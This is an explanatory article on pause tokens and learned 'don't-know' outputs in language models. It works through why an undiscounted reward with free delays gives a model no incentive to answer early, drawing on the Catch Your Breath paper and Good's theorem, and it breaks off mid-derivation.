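# Why undiscounted rewards with free delays give language models no incentive to spend computation sensibly

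## What does it mean for a language model to choose when to answer?

A language model writes text, such as a chatbot's reply, one piece at a time by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Ordinarily, the amount of computation for each piece depends only on the length of the text so far, however hard the piece is. Several newer designs let a model delay its answer to compute for longer. This is useful only if the model delays when extra computation helps and answers promptly otherwise. Whether it learns to do so depends on how training scores its answers. If a correct answer earns the same score early or late, and every request for more time is granted, nothing seems to teach the model to answer quickly.

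### One forward pass per token

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In training, the model reads a passage up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half on the correct token gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty. In use, there is no correct token to compare with. The model emits a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs again on the longer text, until it emits a special halt token or reaches its maximum length. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) calls this loop autoregressive decoding.

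Each run is a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the pass goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector (a list of numbers) for every token so far. The last vector in the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. After K tokens, each layer has computed only K vectors, and the model must predict the next token from those. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) calls this limit arbitrary and looks for a simple way around it.

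### Pause tokens

Goyal and colleagues use a pause token, an input token with no content. Ten pauses at the end of a question give each layer ten more vectors to compute before the answer begins. Each pause adds one step, meaning a forward pass in which the model could give its answer. In their method, though, the model has no influence over the number of steps. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, they inserted pauses at random positions, amounting to 10% of each sequence. The loss left out only the positions where the next token was a pause, so in a run of pauses only the output at the last one counted. During fine-tuning, the shorter phase on a particular task, they appended a fixed number of pauses, 10 or 50, to every question, and the loss counted only the answer after the last pause.

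On a model with one billion parameters, which is small by present standards, this beat ordinary training on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a given passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results, and feeding rows of full stops to an ordinarily trained model gave no benefit. On GSM8K, ten pauses helped, but with fifty, accuracy fell back to that of the model without pauses. The best number differed by task, so a number fixed in advance, rather than chosen by the model, will be wrong for some inputs.

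Goyal and colleagues attribute the benefit of pauses, which carry no content, to the extra calculations the model can do side by side within each layer, though pauses add no layers. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved a version of this idea. They showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute some functions only with pauses. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity (deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones) with pauses and appeared unable to learn it without them. The proof shows that parameters for computing these functions exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

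A second explanation starts from the two functions of each vector, which are to predict the next token and to store information that later positions will read. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, trained models of five sizes with an additional step before every prediction. At the largest size, 1.7 billion parameters, the cross-entropy loss on unseen text fell from 2.458 to 2.410 with the extra step alone, and to 2.390 when the two functions were also given to separate vectors. The extra step alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement at the largest size and half of it at the smallest. Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, found that a related extra pass, applied throughout training, lowered the loss of a one-billion-parameter model. But the model with the extra pass did slightly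 worse than an ordinary model trained on more text with the same total number of arithmetic operations.

These gains may not come only from waiting. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses also change training. In their small synthetic experiment, training with pauses overwrote about four times less of what the model had learned before. Such an effect can persist even when the finished model never pauses. But when Goyal and colleagues tested a model with pauses in pretraining and none afterwards, it showed clear gains on only two of the nine tasks. On most of their tasks, then, the gains seem to have come from the delay itself.

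### A model that can ask for another step

*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, raises a different objection to the fixed schedule. Suppose the text is "lost his mind", with two pauses inserted before "mind". At "his", the model has no information that pauses will follow, so it has to be ready to output "mind" immediately. If it does, that answer doesn't count, because training uses only the output after the second pause. The paper proposes giving the model a special "don't know" token, which it can output to put off answering and request another step.

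A language model "chooses" when to answer only in the sense that, at each step, it assigns a probability to the don't-know output alongside its probabilities for ordinary tokens, and training can raise or lower that probability. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, the network is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the result, and training changes the policy to increase the expected reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for a correct answer is 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at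 the third. A discount factor of 1 leaves the reward undiscounted, so delay does not reduce it.

For a single token, the model has at most $M$ steps, one on the real input token and one on each of up to $M-1$ pauses. At step $i$ it delays with probability $d_i$ and answers with probability $1-d_i$. An answer at step $i$ is correct with probability $t_i$. A correct answer gets a reward of $\gamma_i$, the product of the discounts up to that step, and a wrong one gets nothing.

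The environment can also end the process early with an imposed deadline. The deadline is drawn before the first step and falls at step $i$ with prior probability $\omega_i$. The model does not know the deadline in advance, and when it arrives the model must give whatever answer it has. At the last step the model cannot ask for another step, so $d_M = 0$.

The stopping time $S$ is the step at which the answer comes. For the model to answer at exactly step $i$, it must have asked for a delay at every earlier step. Then there are two possibilities: the deadline falls at $i$, and the model answers whether it wanted more time or not, or the deadline lies further off and the model answers of its own accord. Adding the two gives

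$$\Pr(S=i) = \Big(\omega_i + (1-d_i)\sum_{j=i+1}^{M}\omega_j\Big)\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} d_j .$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the expected discounted accuracy:

$$\ell = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Pr(S=i)\,\gamma_i\,t_i .$$

With $M=1$ and no discount, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log t_1$. For any one token, lowering the loss is equivalent to raising the expected reward. Across many tokens the two objectives differ, because the logarithm penalises a token with very low expected accuracy far more heavily than a simple average would.

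Galashov and colleagues treat the older method as a special case in which every $\gamma_i$ is 1 and the model always delays its answer until a deadline set by the environment. If the training data have two pauses after a random tenth of the tokens, then $M=3$ and the prior probabilities of a deadline at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Once the environment has drawn a deadline for a token, the loss is only the cross-entropy at that step.

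### One token with three steps

In this invented example, the model has read "lost his" and may take up to three steps. Its chance of producing "mind" is 0.2 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.6 at the third. It asks for a delay with probability 0.8 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. The environment grants every request, so the deadline has prior probability 1 of falling at step 3, and there is no discount.

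| Step | Chance of asking for a delay | Chance that an answer here is correct | Chance that the answer comes here | Contribution to expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.24 |

The expected accuracy is 0.48, and the loss is $-\log 0.48$, or about 0.73. Suppose the deadline instead falls at the three steps with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while the model's own probabilities stay the same. The chance of an answer at step 1 doubles to 0.4, because the environment now forces some answers that the model would have delayed. The chance stays at 0.4 at step 2 and drops to 0.2 at step 3. Expected accuracy falls to 0.40, and the loss rises to 0.92. If we keep the generous deadline but discount by 0.9 per step, a correct answer is worth less when it comes later, which isn't true in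 the other two settings. The three steps then contribute 0.04, 0.18 and about 0.19, and the loss is 0.88.

Training computes this loss directly, without trial and error. Galashov and colleagues insert all $M-1$ pauses after every real token and run the steps in parallel, which makes every $d_i$ and $t_i$ available at once, so training can adjust both together. They do the same when the trained model is in use. Answering at step 1 therefore saves hardly any computation, because the later steps run anyway and the don't-know probabilities determine which output counts. They call the extra computation trivial and think a likelier drawback is that the pauses clutter the model's input.

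Pretraining doesn't teach a model to emit the don't-know output, and training can hardly reinforce an action that the model almost never takes. Galashov and colleagues therefore assigned an unused token to this output and shifted the model's outputs to give that token a high prior probability, 0.9 in one set of fine-tuning experiments. The model began with a strong bias towards waiting and had to learn when to answer.

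### Writing as a way of waiting

Many current models instead delay their answers by writing out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. Each reasoning token requires a forward pass, as a pause does, but the model generates the token and reads it back, so each pass can build on the result of the one before. Goyal and colleagues explain that with $L$ layers, $m$ reasoning tokens allow roughly $m \times L$ operations in sequence, whereas pauses leave the sequence at $L$. London and Kanade therefore rank pauses as strictly less expressive than chains of thought, though easier to run in parallel.

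A language model faces a similar decision problem. At each step, it can take more time by writing another reasoning token, or stop reasoning and start its answer. Models are usually trained to do this by trial-and-error reinforcement learning. In a common version, described by Kim and colleagues, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. If the score is an outcome reward, the length of the reasoning is not part of it.

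A cap on the number of tokens serves as the imposed deadline. In the Catch Your Breath problem, the model still answers when the deadline arrives, but a reasoning model that hits its cap may not have reached an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore records correctness only for responses that end before the cap.

Writing more does not always bring a model closer to its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced models to answer at successive points in their reasoning and found that about half of all reasoning tokens came after the answer had reached its final value. A model can also decide in advance roughly how long to delay its answer. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems,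 its responses were 41% shorter on average than the original model's, and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original.

### Calibrated waiting

These designs are all meant to produce calibrated waiting, in which a model takes more steps when, and only when, they are expected to improve the answer enough to justify the extra computation. This is a stricter standard than waiting whenever the next token is uncertain. After "The winning lottery number was", a model's probabilities should be spread over many tokens, and further computation will not help. They may be just as spread out after "17 × 24 =", where a few more steps may settle the answer. Galashov and colleagues object on these grounds to rules that insert a pause wherever the probabilities are spread out, since such rules treat both cases the same way.

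Their account of good behaviour has two parts. The don't-know probability should be low where the chance of a correct answer is high, and high where that chance is low. The model should also answer at step $i$ unless its answer is likely to improve at step $i+1$. The first part fails the lottery test. The second comes closer, but it covers only the next step. If the chances of a correct answer over three steps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a model that follows it stops at the first step and misses the improvement at the third. Calibrated waiting requires weighing the possible improvement over all the remaining steps against the computation they use.

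## Why does a free delay leave the model no reason to answer early?

Calibrated waiting requires weighing the benefit of another step against the penalty for delay. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Galashov and colleagues pointed out that their loss can omit this penalty. If every $\gamma_i$ is 1 and the environment grants every request for a delay, a correct answer earns the same reward at step 1 as at step $M$. A delay that is always available and never lowers the reward is a free delay. With free delays the model has no incentive to answer early, and Galashov and colleagues acknowledge that it may waste pauses as a result. The model they trained did not wait as long as it could, but something other than a reward for speed must explain this.

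### The value of one more step

The claim follows from a short calculation. Let $V_i$ be the reward the model can expect once it has reached step $i$, with its current probabilities of waiting and of being correct. With probability $1-d_i$ it answers, and expects $\gamma_i t_i$. With probability $d_i$ it asks for a delay, gets it, and expects whatever the next step is worth. So

$$V_i = (1-d_i)\,\gamma_i t_i + d_i V_{i+1}, \qquad V_M = \gamma_M t_M .$$

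$V_1$ is the expected reward for the whole token, and the loss is $-\log V_1$. In the "lost his mind" example, the chances of a correct answer at the three steps were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the probability of a delay was 0.8 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. Working backwards gives $V_3 = 0.6$, $V_2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.55$, and $V_1 = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.48$, the same figure as before.

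The equation for $V_i$ can also take the form $V_i = \gamma_i t_i + d_i\,(V_{i+1} - \gamma_i t_i)$. The term in brackets is the expected reward from waiting minus the expected reward from answering now. If it is positive, a higher probability of waiting raises $V_i$, and if it is negative, a higher probability of waiting lowers it. Step $i$ matters only when the model gets that far, so the effect on the whole token also includes the chance of reaching it:

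$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial d_i} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} d_j\Big)\big(V_{i+1} - \gamma_i t_i\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d_i} = -\frac{1}{V_1}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial d_i} .$$

Training lowers the loss, so it pushes $d_i$ up where the bracket is positive and down where it is negative. The chance of reaching the step and the division by $V_1$ change how hard training pushes, but they can't reverse the direction. (An appendix to the later version of the paper prints $V_i$ in the denominator where the chain rule gives $V_1$. The sign is the same either way.)

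In the example, the effect of waiting is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 at the first step and 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.08 at the second. Both are positive, so training pushes the model to wait more at both steps. If nothing else changed, it would eventually always wait until step 3, with an expected accuracy of 0.6.

Without a discount, the bracket is $V_{i+1} - t_i$, the difference between two chances of being correct. This difference does not depend on how many steps it takes to get from one to the other.

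### Equal, rising and falling accuracy

$V_{i+1}$ is an average of the later accuracies, weighted by the probability that the model stops at each step. The model's best choice therefore depends on how accuracy changes from step to step.

If accuracy is the same at every step, the model earns the same reward however long it waits, so training on that token doesn't change its waiting probabilities. Every delay on such a token is useless, but training on it doesn't correct a model that starts with a strong bias towards waiting, as the fine-tuned models in the *Catch Your Breath* experiments did.

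If accuracy rises at every step, every later accuracy is higher than the current one, and so is their average. The best policy is then to ask for every available delay. A smaller improvement weakens the incentive to wait but doesn't change the best policy. Even a gain of one in a thousand justifies waiting when delay carries no penalty.

The objective can favour an early answer here only if accuracy falls with delay. If every later answer would be worse, $V_{i+1}$ is below $t_i$ and training pushes the model to answer at once. This saves computation, but only as a side effect of favouring the better answer.

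Galashov and colleagues remark that additional pauses should not harm performance. A later step can read the vectors that the model computed at earlier steps, so a sufficiently well-trained model could at least reproduce its earlier answer. Real networks don't always do this. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, fifty pauses gave lower accuracy on school mathematics problems than ten did.

Galashov and colleagues also write that even without time pressure, a model has to learn from training which step to answer at, and that it does so through its don't-know output. This is compatible with the model having no reason to answer early. The loss rewards the model for finding the step at which its accuracy is highest. It doesn't reward the model for choosing the earliest of several equally good steps or for passing up a tiny improvement, both of which calibrated waiting requires.

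A temporary dip in accuracy can lead training to favor early answers even when delays are free. Suppose the chances of a correct answer at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Step 3 is the best place to stop, but whether training pushes the model to wait at step 1 depends on what the model currently does at step 2. If it waits there with probability 0.2, then $V_2$ is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. That is less than 0.5, so training pushes the model to answer at step 1. Once the probability of waiting at step 2 exceeds one half, $V_2$ exceeds 0.5 and training pushes the model to wait at step 1 instead. A model could therefore settle on early answers because it had not yet learned to wait through a bad step, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had learned to save computation.

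### Three delays for the last hundredth

In an invented example, a token has four available steps, and the chance of a correct answer at each is 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86, in that order. Delays are free and rewards are not discounted.

| Step | Chance that an answer here is correct | Best expected reward from waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
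| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | no further step | none |

Waiting improves accuracy at each of the first three steps, so the best policy is to answer at step 4. The first delay adds 0.30, the second 0.05 and the third 0.01. Over a thousand tokens like this one, the third delay uses a thousand more steps and produces about ten more correct answers. Whether those answers justify the extra computation depends on how much a step of computation and a correct answer are each worth, and the reward includes neither value. If the accuracy at step 4 were 0.8501 instead of 0.86, the best policy would still be to wait for it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the best policy would be to answer at step 2.

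Free delays also remove any reason to save steps for the tokens that need them. Suppose a second, much easier token has chances of a correct answer of 0.970, 0.971, 0.972 and 0.973 at successive steps. Waiting until the last step adds 0.36 to the chance on the hard token and 0.003 on the easy one, but the best policy is to wait on both, because each token has its own three delays and using them on one leaves the other's unchanged. The two tokens would therefore take the same number of steps, and you couldn't tell from that number which was hard. If they had to share three delays, the best policy would be to use all of them on the hard token.

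An unnecessary delay wastes very little when all the pauses run in parallel anyway. But Galashov and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the system inserts a pause only when the model outputs a request for one, so the model has to run one step at a time. They suggest introducing this kind of waiting during reinforcement learning, when models already generate text one step at a time. In this arrangement, three unnecessary delays add three forward passes in sequence, and the user waits longer for the text.

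Always waiting can also reinforce itself. A small improvement in $t_i$ raises $V_1$ by $\gamma_i \Pr(S=i)$ times as much, where $\Pr(S=i)$ is the chance that the model answers at step $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the discount. If the model always waits until step 4, that chance is zero at the first three steps, so the loss doesn't directly train the answers there. Those answers may improve anyway, because all the steps share the same parameters. But if they improve less than the answer at step 4, the accuracy gap grows and waiting becomes more advantageous.

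### Would a deadline help?

The deadline in the *Catch Your Breath* problem creates much less time pressure than it appears to, because the answer the model has when the deadline arrives still counts in full.

Let $h_i$ be the chance that the deadline falls at step $i$ if it has not fallen earlier. A model that asks for a delay at step $i$ now has two possible outcomes. With probability $h_i$ the environment refuses, and the model gives its current answer. With probability $1-h_i$ it gets the delay. The expected reward becomes

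$$V_i = (1-d_i)\,\gamma_i t_i + d_i\big[h_i\gamma_i t_i + (1-h_i)V_{i+1}\big] = \gamma_i t_i + d_i(1-h_i)\big(V_{i+1} - \gamma_i t_i\big).$$

The difference in the last bracket has the same form as before, but it is now multiplied by the chance that the environment grants the delay. That chance is positive unless refusal is certain, so it doesn't change the sign of the difference. $V_{i+1}$ may be lower than it was, because later deadlines can cut the waiting short. But if accuracy rises at every step and there is no discount, even the earliest of those later answers is better than the current one, so $V_{i+1}$ still exceeds $t_i$. The model should therefore always ask for a delay, since if it is refused, it gives the same answer it would have given without asking.

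Suppose, in the four-step example, that the deadline is equally likely to fall at each step. A model that always asks for more time has an expected accuracy of 0.7525, the average of the four accuracies. A model that asks once and then answers voluntarily at step 2 gets 0.725. The deadline cuts the average number of steps from 4 to 2.5 by interrupting the model on easy and hard tokens alike, and expected accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.7525.

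A deadline of this kind does give training a reason to improve early answers, because they now have some chance of counting. It can also change the best policy where accuracy dips. If the chances of being correct at three successive steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and the deadline forces the model to answer at the second step more than half the time, it is better to answer at the first. The reason to answer early is again falling accuracy, since waiting risks having to give a worse answer.

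The outcome is different if a model that is still asking for time when the deadline arrives forfeits the reward. The refusal then pays nothing, and the effect of asking has the sign of

$$(1-h_i)V_{i+1} - \gamma_i t_i .$$

The chance of surviving to the next step now multiplies only the later reward, as a discount factor would. In the example with no other discount, a 2% chance of forfeiture at each step removes the third delay, because 0.98 × 0.86 is about 0.843, less than the 0.85 available at step 3. A 6% chance also removes the second delay, because 0.94 × 0.85 is 0.799, less than the 0.80 available at step 2.

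This works only if the deadline is uncertain. If the model can always foresee the step at which forfeiture comes, $h_i$ is zero at every earlier step, so a model whose accuracy keeps rising does best by answering just before the deadline.

### Good's theorem

The same reasoning applies well beyond language models. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good asked why a rational person should collect more evidence instead of acting on what they already have. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence", he gave a short proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The argument is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected article that Hosiasson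 published in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that L. J. Savage had also shown in 1954 that free information never has negative expected utility.

The proof needs only a few lines. An agent must choose one of the acts $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and can first make an observation with possible results $E_1, \ldots, E_m$. Write $U(A_j \mid E_k)$ for the expected utility of act $A_j$ if the result is $E_k$. An agent that chooses now has to choose the same act whatever the result would have been, so the best it can expect is

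$$\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(A_j \mid E_k).$$

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, and expects

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j U(A_j \mid E_k).$$

Let $A^*$ be the act that the uninformed agent would choose. The informed agent can still choose $A^*$ after any result, so its best act given that result is at least as good as $A^*$. Averaging over the results, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the informed agent's expected value is at least as large as the uninformed agent's. It is strictly larger if some result with positive probability would make another act better than $A^*$.

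For example, suppose a model has to choose between "mind" and "keys" and gives "mind" a probability of 0.6. One more step would move this to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.6. But at 0.3 the model would switch to "keys", which would then have a probability of 0.7. Its overall chance of being right therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7. If the step could only move the probability to 0.65 or 0.55, the model would choose "mind" in either case and gain nothing. Good's theorem therefore rules out an expected loss from taking the free step but doesn't guarantee a gain.

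The theorem assumes that the agent revises its probabilities by conditionalization, meaning that after learning $E_k$ it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on $E_k$. The agent must then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and it must expect in advance to do both. The observation must have no cost that the agent cares about, and it must not alter the facts on which the success of the acts depends. The acts must also still be available afterwards. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false without such restrictions. For instance, someone who spends another week inspecting a house may lose it to another buyer. A deadline with forfeiture violates the same assumption, because it takes away an answer that the model could have given.

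Graves proved that the result also holds for an agent that learns nothing for certain and revises its beliefs by Richard Jeffrey's probability kinematics, a rule for updating on evidence that only makes some propositions more or less probable.

An additional forward pass adds to the work the model has done on the text but leaves the text unchanged, so it is not an observation in Good's sense. Galashov and colleagues describe the uncertainty behind the don't-know output as that of a model that has not yet performed enough operations. Savage's ideal agent has no such uncertainty, because it has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Good's theorem applies here only if we treat the result of the next step as the evidence.

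On that reading, most of the assumptions hold. The reward doesn't penalize the extra step, the correct token doesn't change while the model waits, and the earlier answer remains available. The doubtful assumption is that the model will use its computation well, because a trained network isn't guaranteed to revise its probabilities sensibly. The model's only reason to stop early is that accuracy can fall when it revises them badly.

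Good defended finding out more before acting, and his argument works well when the person deciding also bears the costs. In training, whoever runs the model pays for each step, but the reward does not include that cost. A model that follows Good's argument perfectly will therefore use computation that its operator would rather have saved.

### When there is no last step

All of these calculations work backwards from a last step, $M$. Without a last step, an agent that does not discount the future may have no best time to stop. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in a 1983 article in the journal *Noûs*, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells it. A bottle of EverBetter Wine goes on improving forever. Whichever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would have been better, but an owner who always waits for the next day never drinks it.

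A model with unlimited free delays could be in the same position. Suppose its chance of a correct answer is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. No step is the best one to stop at, and there is no best way to stop at random either. If the model asks for another delay with the same probability at every step, its expected accuracy is about 0.83 when that probability is 0.9, 0.96 when it is 0.99, and 0.994 when it is 0.999. At a probability of exactly 1, the model never answers and its expected accuracy drops to zero, so training that kept improving such a policy would move it steadily towards the worst policy available.

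*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a close relative of Pollock's puzzle. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. At the end of that day he gets the same offer again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he is already owed. Every offer is worth taking, so he takes them all and spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues regard excluding infinite sequences of choices from decision theory as a last resort. They reject calling each choice rational but the whole series irrational, because people make decisions one at a time, and a verdict on the whole series would give them no reason to decide any single one differently.

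In their view, ordinary decision theory can handle such cases if applied carefully, and the ability to make binding commitments can save even a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss. If the man could bind himself to stop after a hundred offers, he would get two hundred days in Heaven for a hundred in Hell. A commitment to stop after a hundred and one would be slightly better, so he still has no best choice, but almost any commitment is better than none.

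Language models have a last step because their designers set a maximum length. In the pause-token design, this limit guarantees that the model answers and that there is a best time to answer. But as long as accuracy keeps rising and delays are free, the best time is the last step allowed. If a designer raises the limit from four steps to four thousand, the best stopping time also moves from four to four thousand, however little the added steps improve the answer.

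## If waiting was free, why did one trained model not always wait?

When accuracy keeps rising and delays are free, a model does best by waiting until the last step it is allowed. Galashov and colleagues trained language models with up to three free pauses after every token and no discount. One model answered before the last pause on many tokens, and it predicted text better than a model that always waited. Galashov and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from controlling when it answers. But their loss also averages the predictions from several steps, and an average can be better than any single prediction in it. Answering early some of the time can therefore lower the loss even when waiting is free.

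### Three free pauses after every token

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned two Google models, Gemma1-2B and Gemma3-4B, which have about two and four billion parameters. They trained them on 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. They inserted one, two or three pauses after every token, so with three pauses per token, each sequence filled 8,192 positions.

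Some of the models had fixed pauses and always answered after the last one, as in the method of Goyal and colleagues. Others were trained with the Catch Your Breath loss and could answer at any step. These models received every delay they requested.

Goyal and colleagues got mixed results when they added fixed pauses only in fine-tuning, but fixed pauses helped here. Galashov and colleagues suggest that their changes to the method explain the difference. They used different tokens for the first, second and third pauses in a run, gave all the pauses in a run the same position number, and put pauses after every token instead of at a few random places.

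Each model's score was its perplexity on 160,000 unseen sequences. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

| Training | Gemma1-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.018 | 11.765 |
| No pauses | 12.173 | 10.670 |
| No pauses, four times as much text | 11.953 | 10.694 |
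| One fixed pause | 12.098 | 10.512 |
| Two fixed pauses | 12.024 | 10.422 |
| Three fixed pauses | 11.983 | 10.359 |
| Up to one pause, new loss | 11.865 | 10.351 |
| Up to two pauses, new loss | 11.758 | 10.210 |
| Up to three pauses, new loss | 11.657 | 10.131 |

With three pauses available, the new loss gave a perplexity 2.7% lower than fixed pauses on the smaller model and 2.2% lower on the larger one. On the larger model, the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities rose from 9.65% to 9.87%. The gain is small but reliable. When Galashov and colleagues repeated the Gemma3-4B runs three times with the training data in different orders, the perplexities differed by at most 0.005. When they trained Gemma1-2B from scratch, the advantage grew to 3.6%, with a perplexity of 12.054 compared with 12.500 for fixed pauses.

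The row with four times as much text uses the same amount of computation as three pauses, because real tokens fill the positions the pauses would take up. On Gemma1-2B, the extra text helped slightly more than three fixed pauses, but less than even one pause with the new loss.

Galashov and colleagues also express the gain as a saving in data. With the new loss, Gemma1-2B needed a third of the training text to match the model without pauses, and less than two thirds of it to beat fixed pauses. The first saving doesn't reduce computation, because a third of the text with three pauses after every token still fills a third more positions than the full text without pauses. The saving over fixed pauses does, because both methods fill the same number of positions per token.

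The results were less clear on standard tests. Galashov and colleagues tested the Gemma3-4B models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations; MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 24.68% | 49.16% | 47.60% |
| Three fixed pauses | 24.74% | 52.70% | 53.37% |
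| Up to three pauses, new loss | 27.94% | 54.00% | 53.67% |

The largest gain over fixed pauses was on HellaSwag, but these models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.58% for the ordinary Gemma3-4B, so either the fine-tuning or the scoring method must have lowered the result drastically. On GSM8K, models trained with the new loss solved about four more of the 1,319 test problems than models with fixed pauses did. The models had also needed further training on GSM8K problems, because after fine-tuning on web text they solved none of them without examples. MMLU gives the best evidence of the three, with a gain of 1.3 points over thousands of questions.

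### The pauses the model left unused

Galashov and colleagues used the don't-know probabilities to compute an expected number of pauses for every token, using Gemma1-2B with three pauses, no discount and no deadline. The number was low after fragments such as "isn" and "didn", and after "according", where the next token is almost certain. It was high after plural nouns such as "devices", "students" and "families". In one sample it was high after "traditional" but did not rise for a string of digits.

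In October 2025, Galashov and colleagues warned that a model with free delays may waste pauses. They are more optimistic in the current version of their paper, from 2026. In the introduction, they report testing penalties for slow answers and conclude that the loss "naturally drives the model to respond efficiently" without them, as they had conjectured. But where they present the stopping times, they call the result surprising, because extra pauses shouldn't harm performance. The mathematics hasn't changed, and an appendix to the current version shows that, without a discount, training lowers a don't-know probability only where later steps would do worse.

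"Efficiently" can only refer to the step at which the model answers. The system processed all three pauses after every token, regardless of how many the model used, so stopping early saved no computation. Galashov and colleagues acknowledge this and write that saving computation was not their motive.

### Does it help to answer when ready?

Galashov and colleagues argue that the model stops early because this lets it answer as soon as it is ready. With fixed pauses, a model that already predicts well at the first step must hold its answer until the last pause.

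Delaying an answer can lower the reward only if the answer gets worse in the meantime, which sometimes happens in real networks. But waiting helped the models with fixed pauses on average, since their perplexity improved with each added pause. If later steps do worse on some tokens, gains on other tokens must outweigh those losses.

Three pauses followed every token, so the model with fixed pauses could learn to expect them. Uncertainty about whether a pause was coming therefore can't explain that model's disadvantage.

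To test their explanation, Galashov and colleagues took away some of the model's control by imposing deadlines. In one run, the deadline was equally likely to fall at each of the four steps. In another, it was four times as likely to fall at the first or last step as at either of the middle ones. Perplexity became much worse in both runs, which they take as evidence that the gain came from that control.

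But the deadlines reduced the model's computation as well as its control. A model that always waited would have had only 2.5 steps on average under either schedule, whereas the model with fixed pauses always had four. Accuracy would therefore have fallen even if the freedom to choose had never helped.

The deadlines also had an effect that Galashov and colleagues call paradoxical. Models that the environment often stopped early learned to prefer later answers than models it left alone did. The researchers suggest that the higher don't-know probabilities may simply reflect the models' worse performance. As we saw earlier, a deadline of this kind gives a model little reason to hurry, which explains why the deadlines didn't make the models faster, but not why they made them slower.

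### Averaging the predictions of several steps

A different explanation follows from the form of the loss. The published results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The previous section worked out the best policy for a single correct token. But a model sets its don't-know probabilities from the text so far, before it knows which token is correct, so the same probabilities have to serve every token that might follow. Let $f(y)$ be how often token $y$ follows a given text, $p_i(y)$ the probability that the model gives it at step $i$, and $s_i$ the chance that the model answers at step $i$. Without a discount, the expected accuracy and the average loss are

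$$A = \sum_i s_i \sum_y f(y)\,p_i(y), \qquad L = -\sum_y f(y)\,\log \sum_i s_i\,p_i(y).$$

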